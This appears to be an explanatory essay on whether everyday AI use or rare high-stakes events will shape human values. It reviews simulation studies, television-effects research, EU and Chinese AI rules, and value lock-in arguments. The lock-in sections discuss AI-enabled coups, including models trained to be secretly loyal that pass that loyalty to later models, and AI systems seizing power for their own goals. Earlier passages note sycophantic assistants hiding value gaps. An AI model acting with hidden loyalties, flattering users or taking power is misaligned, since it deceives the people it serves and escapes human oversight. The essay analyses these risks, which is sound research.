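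In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind imagine a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. They simulate 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. A list of 60 numbers represents each user's values, and a second list represents her assistant's estimate of them. A third, which the researchers call the environment, represents the values that would serve her best in current conditions. The environment keeps changing, as it might when a population ages or a new technology arrives.

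Users' values change for four reasons. People learn from experience, which moves them towards the environment. They are also drawn towards the average values of their friends and towards their assistant's picture of them, and they change a little at random. If we leave out friends and chance, two equations describe each step:

- new *V* = *V* + *w*(*E* − *V*) + *α*(*M* − *V*)
- new *M* = *M* + *λ*(*V* − *M*)

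Here *V* stands for the user's values, *E* for the environment and *M* for the assistant's picture of the user. The user learns from experience at rate *w*, the assistant influences her with strength *α*, and it updates its picture of her at rate *λ*. Because the assistant bases its picture on her past values, it pulls her back towards them.

If the environment moves at a steady speed, the user ends up (1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w* steps behind it. The table uses the researchers' default of 0.05 for *w*. The last column applies the same equations to a sudden change in the environment.

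| Assistant's influence (*α*) | Assistant's updating (*λ*) | Steps behind a steady change | Steps to adapt halfway to a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,020 | about 670 |

Strong influence does limited harm if the assistant keeps up with its user, but it is dangerous if the assistant updates slowly. In the full simulations, recovery from a sudden change took much longer when influence was strong (*α* above 0.25) and updating was slow (*λ* below 0.1).

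What Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in is only a delay in these two equations, because the user eventually adapts to a sudden change as long as the assistant updates at all. Whether 670 steps counts as "a very long time" depends on the length of a step, which is undefined in the model.

Users might not notice the delay. In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, and that picture can be accurate even when both user and assistant are out of date. Sycophancy makes the delay harder to notice by hiding any gap between what the assistant assumes and what the user now believes.

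The delay can also spread to institutions. Suppose laws and customs follow people's average values as fast as individuals learn from experience. The environment then moves at half the speed it otherwise would, even without assistants. With *α* at 0.5 and *λ* at 0.1, it moves at a seventh of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because people hold back their institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

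None of this makes people more alike, since each assistant keeps its user close to her own past. Convergence comes from two other parts of the model. If friends influence people much more than experience does, everyone moves towards the same average, but this would happen without AI. People also converge if developers give every assistant the same values.

A small addition to the equations shows how strong the second route could be. Suppose assistants pull all users towards one fixed set of values with strength *c*, while experience pulls them towards the values that suit their own communities with strength *w*. Users settle between the two, and the differences between communities shrink to *w*/(*w* + *c*) of their original size. If the two pulls are equally strong, the differences halve and stay that way for as long as the assistants keep pulling.

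The researchers chose the model's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. They also treat any distance from the environment as a loss. They concede that if society were moving in a harmful direction, such as the erosion of human rights, an assistant could protect people by keeping them attached to older values. The assistant would need to tell harmful shifts from legitimate ones, and the equations do not help with that.

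### A population that convinces itself

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a population that shares one AI. Each person estimates an unknown number and gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at every step. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. But they treat the announcement as independent evidence when it already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count those estimates twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

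The outcome depends on the product of three quantities: the number of users, how much the AI trusts each user, and how much each user trusts the AI. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the right number, but if it is above 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong one. With 100 users, the group goes wrong even if both trust levels are only slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself.

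The product would not necessarily exceed 1 even with a billion users, because an AI would probably give each person less weight as the number of users grew. If the weights always added up to 1, the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than their own judgment. Some of the users in the previous section did, but most people probably do not. The result also concerns facts, and it may not apply to values, because there is no correct number for how highly to rank fairness.

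Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents run by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an AI authority summarised everyone's opinions and the agents updated their own. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the researchers had instructed the agents to consult the authority and set how much they trusted it, and the agents got no new outside evidence, so there was little to stop them from converging.

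The researchers then looked for the feedback loop in 837,989 conversations from a site where 167,062 people used ChatGPT's models over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to less variety after new versions, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

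Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why variety dropped. It might have dropped because a new version attracted different tasks or responded differently, without having learned anything from earlier users. The topics people raise are also a poor guide to their values. Someone who starts using a chatbot for tax forms will mention morality less often, but may care about it as much as before.

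### Competition and personalization

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied 100 open-ended requests and found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common. Competition between companies may therefore not weaken the feedback loop, as it would if their models gave people different views.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) attributes much of this similarity to the models answering the same request. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's similarity threshold 20 to 32 percent of the time. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request may not explain all of the similarity. Some prompt wordings also reliably produced more varied answers.

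User feedback could also make models less alike. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes how models trained on feedback from different political audiences can move towards their own users' views. A single model can also learn to answer according to who is asking. After such training, Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave different answers on about 19 to 24 percent of test questions depending on whether it was told the user was a Democrat or a Republican. The effect was less consistent in another model.

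Personalization would reduce the risk that everyone ends up with the same values, but *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that an assistant which keeps confirming its user's views could leave people with few facts in common. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization only shrinks the echo chamber from the whole population to a single person, and the users in Tomašev and colleagues' model are stuck in echo chambers of this kind. Nobody knows how common this already is. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) says it is an open question how much current assistants adapt to users' opinions.

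### Simulated societies and real people

Simulated people may not change their minds as real people do. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created 1,238 agents based on participants in the World Values Survey and had three AI models play them in 3,895 conversations. Under the stricter of two tests, more than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values in the first two conversations. Only 1.9 to 6.4 percent then drifted over repeated conversations.

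The simulated population still ended up distorted. Agents with moderate positions on both of the survey's main scales should have made up 19.8 percent of the population, but ended up at between 6.6 and 13.0 percent, depending on the model. Most of this shortfall probably arose because the models played moderates badly from the start, rather than because agents became less moderate over time. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI judge assessed the agents' values.

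In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, agents instructed to learn from a trusted authority converged on every topic. Most of Atif and colleagues' agents, which debated with equals, hardly changed their views. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, simulations can show how convergence might happen but not how likely it is among people.

Atif and colleagues cite studies from 2009 and 2026 that followed the same people over time and found their values fairly stable. This suggests that people's values change slowly and that each push on them is small. But any change may also fade slowly, so small pushes could still add up.

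Researchers often measure the stability of values by checking whether the people who scored highest on a value still do so years later. If a widely used model shifted everyone's scores by the same amount, their ranking would not change and their values would look stable. Researchers would also have to compare average scores, and they would need a group that used AI much less to separate AI's influence from everything else that happened in those years.

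A population's values can also change even if few adults change theirs, because younger generations replace older ones. Tomašev and colleagues cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's priorities depend partly on how secure life was in their formative years. Their model omits generational replacement, since nobody in it is born or dies. If everyday AI changes values, the effect may be largest in people who grow up with it, and studies that follow adults would miss most of it.

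## Television and values over decades

The first children to grow up with chatbots are still at school, and no experiment on AI has run for more than a few months. The best evidence on what routine exposure to a medium does over decades comes from television. The economists DellaVigna and La Ferrara reviewed research on the social effects of media and describe most of these effects as by-products of demand for entertainment. Few viewers or broadcasters were thinking about values, because viewers wanted a good story and broadcasters wanted an audience.

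### Places that got television early

People who watch a lot of television differ in many other ways from people who watch little, so comparing the two groups reveals little about how television affects values. Economists instead compare places that got a channel early with places that got it late, where the timing was unrelated to local values. For example, a hill may have blocked the signal, or the government may have given the licence to a political ally elsewhere.

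Suppose one town gets a television channel in 1975 and another gets it in 1985. Between 1974 and 1984, yearly births per 100 women fall from 20 to 15 in the first town and from 18 to 15 in the second. The rate falls by 5 in the first town and by 3 in the second, so the estimated effect of the channel is 2 fewer births per 100 women each year. Lasting differences between the towns and national trends cancel out. The estimate will be off if something else, such as a new clinic, reached the first town at the same time as the channel.

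### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government never had a population policy and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over the same decades, most of the country began watching the 8 p.m. soap opera on the Rede Globo network. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) tested whether the soap operas had contributed to the fall. In the 115 they examined, 72 percent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 percent had one.

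Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so birth rates are less likely to have influenced when an area got the signal. Richer areas still tended to get it first, so the researchers compared each area with itself over time and adjusted for changes in wealth, education and health care. In an earlier version of the paper, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) report that fertility began to fall faster in an area only after Globo arrived.

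The signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of about 10 percent. According to passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), this is about the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling and accounts for roughly 7 percent of the overall decline in fertility. No woman would notice a half-point change in one year, but if it applied throughout the 35 years from age 15 to 49, it would mean about 17 fewer births per 100 women. The effect on viewers was probably larger, because the estimate includes women who lived within range of the signal but had no television.

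Television could also have reduced births by keeping couples up late, whatever was on. Several findings suggest that the stories mattered:

- A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no significant effect on fertility.
- The effect was stronger for women close in age to that year's heroines.
- In areas with the signal, there was a 33 percent chance that the 20 most popular baby names included a current soap opera character's. In areas without it, the chance was 8.5 percent.

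Globo does not seem to have set out to promote smaller families. Its soap operas did not deal with family planning, and they showed small families partly because a plot built around four or five households becomes unmanageable if each has six children. This apparently unintended influence resembles the latent bias of a chatbot. But some of the writers opposed the military government and used their plots to promote freedom and women's independence, and to criticise machismo and traditional religious values.

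A woman may change her behaviour by having fewer children without changing her values. She may have learned that small families were possible, or wanted the money and comfort she saw on screen. *Mass Media and Social Change* (La Ferrara, 2015), a review of this research, concedes that new information is very hard to separate from new preferences. The effect was clearest among women aged 25 to 44 and absent among those under 25, so Globo seems mainly to have led women to stop having children at a younger age. Still, family size in Brazil was closely tied to religion and the role of women, so it is closer to values than most of the opinions in AI experiments are.

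### Cable television and women's status in India

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster measured attitudes directly by surveying 2,700 households in 180 villages, mostly in rural India, each year from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during the second or third year. In the year it arrived, women became less accepting of husbands beating their wives and less likely to want their next child to be a son. They also reported more say in household decisions, and fewer of them were pregnant.

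In *All You Need is Cable TV?* (2018), Iversen and Palmer-Jones reanalysed the data. They reproduced most of the results with the original code, but the results looked weaker on closer inspection. Cable had no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 53.8 percent of the sample. Answers to three of the six questions about when a beating was acceptable did not change.

Jensen and Oster also misdescribed the question that contributed most to the result. They said it asked about a wife whose family had failed to provide expected gifts, but interviewers had asked about a wife who took household money and misused it. About 80 percent of women in the state of Tamil Nadu said that a beating was acceptable in that case, while only 3.1 percent of women in a national survey had said so about missing gifts. Without this question, the overall change in attitudes to beating was smaller and only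 marginally significant. It disappeared when Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every case.

In Jensen and Oster's reply to their critics, cable's effect on women's say in decisions held up on their own measure. But only 21 villages gained cable, so the study had little power to detect small effects, and some of its statistically significant results may be flukes. The study makes it plausible that attitudes changed among women with some schooling, but it does not show that cable transformed the values of rural India.

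### Light entertainment and voting in Italy

In the early 1980s, the businessman Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, began broadcasting in some parts of Italy before others. It showed only entertainment at the time. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that people with early access to the network were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and that the difference lasted for five elections. *Voting Alone?* (2013), an early draft of the study, estimated the difference at 1 to 2 percentage points in 1994. The draft compared towns that received the signal before 1985 with towns that, partly because of the terrain, received it later.

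The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. People who had watched the network's entertainment as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults. Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. Early viewers may also have grown attached to the channels and kept watching when the channels later carried politics. That would be a lasting habit, like following an activist on X, and would not require a change in values.

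This study is especially relevant to value drift because the effect appeared so long after the difference in exposure. By 1994, the towns that got Mediaset late had also been able to watch it for years. If early viewers' shift had faded by 4 percent a week, the rate suggested by conversations with a persuasive AI, almost nothing would have remained after nine years. For half of it to survive, people would have had to keep about 99.85 percent of the shift from each week to the next. The effect of an argument heard on television is unlikely to last that well, but the effect of a child failing to develop a skill, or of an interest in public life never forming, could last much longer.

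### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The longest-lasting effects came from programmes that were not meant to change anyone's vote. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the opposite case, deliberate exposure to political news. They recruited regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and randomly chose some to watch its more liberal rival CNN (*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*). The study included 763 people, who usually watched about 14 hours of Fox a week (Fortune, 2022).

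The CNN group had more than 300 people, who earned $15 an hour and took regular quizzes on what they had seen, according to CJR (2022). They averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week. They learned things that Fox had not covered, and their attitudes became more moderate. Broockman and Kalla call the cause "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that a network reports stories selectively to suit its side. The viewers did not change their party identity or their general views on race, climate change or policing.

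The effects seem to have mostly faded after the payments stopped and people went back to Fox. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". At six hours a week, these viewers watched about 25 hours of CNN during the month, compared with more than 700 hours of Fox in a typical year.

### Years and weeks

The television studies differ in more than the length and purpose of the exposure. In Brazil and India, the places with television still had it when researchers measured the effect, whereas the Fox viewers had gone back to their old channel. The studies therefore don't establish that years of entertainment change people while weeks of political argument do not, although the eight-week chatbot experiment would also fit that conclusion.

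| Study | Did the difference in exposure continue? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yearly births about 5% lower |
| India | Yes | More say for women in decisions; other effects disputed |
| Italy | No, other towns got the network too | 1 to 2 points more votes in 1994, lasting five elections |
| Fox viewers | No, most went back to Fox | Effects mostly faded |

The effects in Brazil and India also appeared quickly. IGC's *Fighting poverty with soap operas* describes birth rates in Brazil as falling sharply in the year after the signal arrived, and the changes in India came within a year of cable's arrival. These studies are weak evidence that tiny influences accumulate over decades. They fit a pattern in which a modest shift appears early and lasts because the exposure continues, as in the earlier formula when *r* is well below 1.

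Only the Italian study found a difference that lasted for many years after exposure had evened out, and the strongest explanation for it involves effects on children. The Fox viewers were adults with settled loyalties, and almost all were Republicans. Watching CNN for a month might have affected young children very differently, or not at all.

The people around a viewer matter too. A woman in Brazil who wanted two children lived among neighbours who had seen the same heroines, while a Fox viewer in the CNN group probably had friends who still watched Fox. IGC notes that people may not act on a new norm until they expect others to do so. An experiment that changes what a few scattered individuals watch would miss this effect, as would nearly all the experiments on chatbots.

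### How far the comparison with AI holds

Everyday AI use is continual, so in this respect it is closer to watching Globo than to watching CNN for a month. If a chatbot has a consistent slant, the effect of each conversation doesn't need to last long, because the user will soon have another conversation.

But a typical Globo soap opera showed the same story to between 60 and 80 million viewers, who could talk about it at work the next day. Two people who ask a chatbot about having children get different answers, and neither sees the other's. This should make it harder for a chatbot to establish a norm, and personalization may shift users' values in different directions. Social media feeds fall between the two, since people see different selections but millions may see the same popular post.

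A chatbot's user can resist its influence in ways that Brazilian soap opera viewers could not, by asking for the other side of an argument or pointing out that her own family is nothing like the example. But the chatbot also adapts its answer to her objection, and conversation persuades people more than a fixed message does. The failure of the rival network's imported programmes suggests that people respond most to stories that resemble their own lives, and a conversation about a user's own marriage is closer to her life than anything on television was to a viewer's.

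The amount of exposure also differs. DellaVigna and La Ferrara cite figures showing that Americans watched an average of 2.7 hours of television a day, about half of their leisure time. Ten short chatbot conversations a week take far less time. Television on that scale could change people just by displacing other activities. La Ferrara describes a study of Indonesia in which villages that received more channels had fewer social groups, such as savings clubs, and lower attendance at their meetings. Chatbots displace very little social life if they replace search engines. If they replace conversations with friends, the Indonesian result is a better guide than the Brazilian one.

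Economists will struggle to repeat these studies with AI. Popular chatbots became available to most of the world within months, so few places got them ten years late for reasons unrelated to local values. Differences in when models became good at particular languages might help, although speakers of those languages differ in many other ways. Research on violent films and television has had the same problem. DellaVigna and La Ferrara know of no credible estimate of the long-run effect of media violence, because hardly any unexposed people were left by the time researchers looked for them.

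## Rare deployments with high stakes

The strongest reason to worry more about rare events is that AI could take away people's freedom to reverse a change in their values. People in the television studies kept that freedom. The Fox viewers who had watched CNN returned to Fox, and a Brazilian couple who wanted five children could still have them. But whoever controlled the most capable AI systems might decide what later generations value, and leave them unable to undo the decision by election or rebellion. One event like that could matter more than decades of small influences from feeds and chatbots.

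Existing law also concentrates on high-stakes uses, though mostly to protect people's safety and rights.

### What the EU bans, lists and leaves alone

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. According to *Risk levels*, a guide to the law by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the vast majority of AI applications present no particular risk. The examples in the table come from that guide, the European Commission's *AI Act* and the Council of the EU. The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

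| Level | Examples | Main rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use them | February 2025 (December 2026 for apps that make fake nude images) |
| High-risk | Sorting job applicants, marking exams, credit scoring | Providers must assess and control the risks before sale | December 2027 (August 2028 for AI in regulated products) |
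| Limited risk | Chatbots | People must know they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games, product suggestions | Almost none | – |

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. As the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out, the amendment did not postpone the rule that chatbots must identify themselves. So for another year, the EU will enforce a rule about everyday chatbots but not its rules about AI that sorts job applicants.

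The ban on harmful manipulation applies only if a technique distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so it may not cover a chatbot that argues covertly for a policy. The assistant that Velez and colleagues tested moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 SD, which probably would not count.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind the most popular chatbots. Companies can follow a code of practice to comply. Under the code, makers of the most capable models assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could include a deliberate campaign to change the beliefs of millions of users, but the category fits an unintended slant much less well.

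### Systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act comes closest to regulating influence on opinion in its rules about elections. It lists as high-risk any system intended to influence an election's result or how people vote. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62*, the purpose is to protect the right to vote from "undue external interference".

Examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include a campaign chatbot that tries to win over voters, AI that targets political advertisements, and an app that matches voters with parties. The category excludes neutral chatbots that tell people where to vote. It also excludes AI that drafts slogans for a party to review, because voters do not deal with it directly.

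The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system as high-risk only if its provider intends it to affect how people vote. They treat the system's actual effect on voters as immaterial, and they exclude general recommendation systems even though these can influence political opinions in practice.

Oddly, this means that X's algorithm is not high-risk if X runs it to hold people's attention, even though Gauthier and colleagues found that it shifted the political opinions of people new to it by 0.12 standard deviations. It also means that a voter advice app with 200 users is high-risk even if it never changes a vote.

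An intention test has a practical advantage because a company has to know which rules apply before it releases a product, when nobody can yet measure the product's effects. But the test excludes latent bias almost by definition, since nobody intends it.

The draft guidelines exclude general-purpose chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* infers that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voter advice tool, but finds it unclear how far this extends. The organisation also wants a separate category for feeds that a company has tuned to promote or suppress election content. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

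### Rules that already cover everyday use

Other laws deal with everyday use more directly. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Their owners must assess each year whether the service endangers public debate, elections or fundamental rights, and reduce any risks they find. They must also offer at least one version of their feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

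The European Commission notes that these duties extend to AI built into very large platforms. They should therefore cover the AI summaries in Google's search results and the ranking of Facebook posts. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search function passed the 45 million threshold in 2025, but the duties begin only after the Commission designates a service.

The Digital Services Act requires companies to look for harm to public debate, which is closer to value drift than anything in the AI Act. But an annual assessment compares a service with its recent past, so a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation a year would be hard to detect, and a company might reasonably attribute it to events in the news.

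China regulates what chatbots say. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under technical requirements from 2024, companies test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable questions, which includes ordinary ones about Chinese politics and history. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed that chatbots imitating human companions should remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

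The Chinese rules treat everyday use as important for values. They also require different companies' chatbots to avoid the same subjects and support the same official principles, which makes the chatbots' influences on users more likely to add up. A government that regulates everyday AI to protect people's values may end up choosing those values.

### Grave harm with little effect on values

A use of AI can ruin people's lives without changing anyone's values. A law meant to prevent such harm should cover that use, so its small effect on values is not a reason to think the EU has its priorities backwards.

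From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The staff could see the score but not the reasons for it. As the authority then applied the rules, a small mistake, such as a missing signature, could oblige a family to repay all the benefit it had received. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

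The model was only part of the cause, since people wrote the harsh repayment rules and human investigators picked out many of the families. Still, the AI Act's high-risk category is for cases like this, and it now includes systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits.

The model did not try to persuade anybody. The parents lost money and trust in the state, but there is little reason to think they came to care less about fairness, and some spent years campaigning for it. The scandal did affect politics. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Pieter Omtzigt, one of the members of parliament who had exposed it, founded a party that won 20 of 150 seats in 2023 and lost them all in 2025. His reputation was only one reason for the party's success, and its collapse had other causes too. But the sequence looks like a large shock that faded, as the formula in the first section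 predicts for an event that does nothing to make its effects last.

Globo's soap operas are the opposite case, since they seem to have changed how many children Brazilians had without doing any obvious harm. So how much harm something does is a poor guide to how much it influences values. Most uses on the EU's high-risk list, such as credit scoring and exam marking, look more like the Dutch case than like a threat to anybody's values. The argument for rare events has to rest on the possibility that AI could make one set of values permanent, which the list hardly mentions.

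### How values could become permanent

Values have never stayed fixed for long, but the philosopher Will MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this doesn't mean they never will. He compares values to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but ends up in one slot.

MacAskill argues that values have kept changing because people who wanted to make them permanent lacked the means. Rulers die, their children disagree with them, and the institutions they leave behind reinterpret their wishes. Rebels, foreign rivals and new technologies disrupt their plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the mental work people do, could weaken each of these forces.

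The most detailed version of the argument is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that institutions run by AGI could preserve a complicated set of goals, and pursue it competently, for millions of years or longer. Forethought summarises how a dominant power might do this with a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
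2. It gives the AGI control of the army and police, or builds military and police AIs that obey the constitution and prevent anyone from making AIs that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly restarts an original copy to check whether the working versions have drifted from their first goals.

In the last step, officials could consult the first interpreter whenever they liked, which has no human equivalent. American judges who disagree about what the framers of the Constitution meant cannot ask James Madison.

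MacAskill describes other routes that don't need such an institution. If leaders could live indefinitely, or leave behind AI copies of themselves, a generation with different values might never replace them. If people could choose the preferences of the AIs they build, and eventually of their own children, each generation could pass on its values exactly. A dictator who could do this would not need secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime. In the earlier formula, these technologies would raise *r*, the fraction of a shift in values that survives, to almost 1.

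MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the long-term future might be by about a third. Most of this reduction would come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgment, and MacAskill is not confident that any of these events will happen.

### A small group in control

To lock in values, someone must have the power to do so. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI would make it easier for a few people to seize control of a country.

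Anyone who tries to take power illegally today needs many other people to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help its master. The model might also pass the loyalty on to later models it helps build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

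AI systems could also take power for themselves if their goals differ from those their developers intended. This could affect the future of human values much as a coup would, except that the AIs' goals would prevail instead of a dictator's. MacAskill thinks such systems would probably go on to build their own civilisation.

None of these routes to a coup requires any citizen to change their mind first, so small effects in the experiments on feeds and chatbots are no reason to think a coup unlikely.

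### Doubts about permanence

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the link between immortality and fixed values in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that companies, cities and nations can last for centuries, but their values often change a great deal. Software does not age, but programmers keep changing it, and it stops working well as everything around it changes. Hanson also doubts that one power would take over the world, which he finds plausible only if a single AI improves itself extremely fast. He finds it easy to imagine a world of many competing immortals.

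The plan to restart an original copy partly answers the first objection, because a company cannot bring back its founder to check on the board. But the original AGI would have to apply its constitution to a world it had never seen. Suppose the constitution guarantees freedom of speech to every person, and a thousand years later someone creates a million copies of one mind. Any answer the original gave would be a new decision about what the text means. Some values might keep their names through this process but lose their original meaning, much as Nguyen's scholar still says she loves truth.

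Forethought answers the second objection by arguing that lock-in does not require a world government. One country could fix its own values and keep a stable share of power, or two countries could have AGI enforce a treaty between them. But these cases would leave some variety in the world.

The whole argument also depends on people learning to give an AI a precise goal that it keeps. Current methods are far from reliable enough. If that doesn't change, a dictator could not count on a constitutional AGI, but AI systems would be more likely to pursue goals of their own.

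Hanson also worries about attempts to prevent a bad lock-in. MacAskill's book suggests that humanity should reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible, and that institutions should limit competition between cultures in the meantime. Hanson thinks that a central power strong enough to enforce this might itself freeze values. A strong international body set up to prevent AI-enabled coups could do the same.

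### A likely small change against an unlikely large one

Suppose everyday use shifts a population's values by an amount *d*, and there is a probability *q* that this shift persists over the very long term. Suppose also that a rare event would shift values by an amount *D* for good, and that its probability is *p*. On average, everyday use then has the larger lasting effect only if

*qd* > *pD*.

On this scale, 1 is the complete replacement of a population's values by somebody else's. If a lock-in has a 5 percent probability and would replace values completely (*D* = 1), *pD* is 0.05. If everyday use moves values a tenth as far (*d* = 0.1), *q* must be above 50 percent for *qd* to exceed *pD*. The table gives the required *q* for other values of *p* and *d*, with *D* still at 1. All these numbers are illustrative.

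| Probability of lock-in (*p*) | Required *q* if *d* = 0.1 | Required *q* if *d* = 0.25 | Required *q* if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | Impossible | 80% | 40% |

The 5 percent is not far from what AI researchers believe. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. But the researchers were guessing about something that has never happened, and the question did not cover a human dictator who uses AI.

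We can roughly estimate *d* from the experiments if we assume that completely replacing people's values would move the average person by 3 SD. If 96 percent of the shift survives each week, weekly pushes of 0.01 SD add up to a total that levels off at 0.25 SD. This makes *d* about 0.08, and *q* would have to exceed 60 percent. If 81 percent survives, the total levels off at about 0.05 SD, and no value of *q* is high enough. If 99 percent survives, the total approaches 1 SD, and *q* needs to exceed only 15 percent. The 96 and 81 percent rates come from experiments on opinions, and values may fade more slowly.

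In these calculations, the shift lasts only while the pushes continue. For *q* to be high, either AI would have to keep influencing people in the same direction for centuries, even though companies now replace their models every few months, or something else would have to preserve the shift. On its face, the comparison therefore favours those who worry about rare events.

The result depends on taking an average, though. With *p* at 5 percent, there is a 95 percent chance that no lock-in happens, and in that case everyday use has more influence on values. "Everyday use" is therefore a reasonable answer to the question of what will probably shape human values over the next century, but someone deciding which danger deserves the next million pounds of research money should look at the average. The two sides may disagree partly because they are answering different questions.

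The comparison also measures only how far values move, not whether the change is good. Everyday use might make people slightly more tolerant, and a lock-in might preserve values that most people would endorse. A single probability for "lock-in" covers outcomes that few people would consider equally bad.

### Drift that happens before a lock-in

Everyday use may help form the values that a lock-in later fixes, although the inequality treats the two kinds of influence as rivals. MacAskill suggests that when people can design new beings, they may give them the moral norms that prevail at the time. In this scenario, ordinary choices by parents, companies and voters combine, without a coup, to remove the next generation's chance to disagree.

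Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a society fixes its prevailing values in this way. Then *q* is at least 30 percent for any drift present at that moment, even if the drift would otherwise have faded within a year. With *d* at 0.1, *qd* is 0.03, less than the 0.05 from the rare event. With *d* at 0.2, *qd* is 0.06, so everyday use contributes more. A slant in the most popular chatbots could last indefinitely if it were present in the year of the decision, even though a stronger one ten years earlier might leave no trace.

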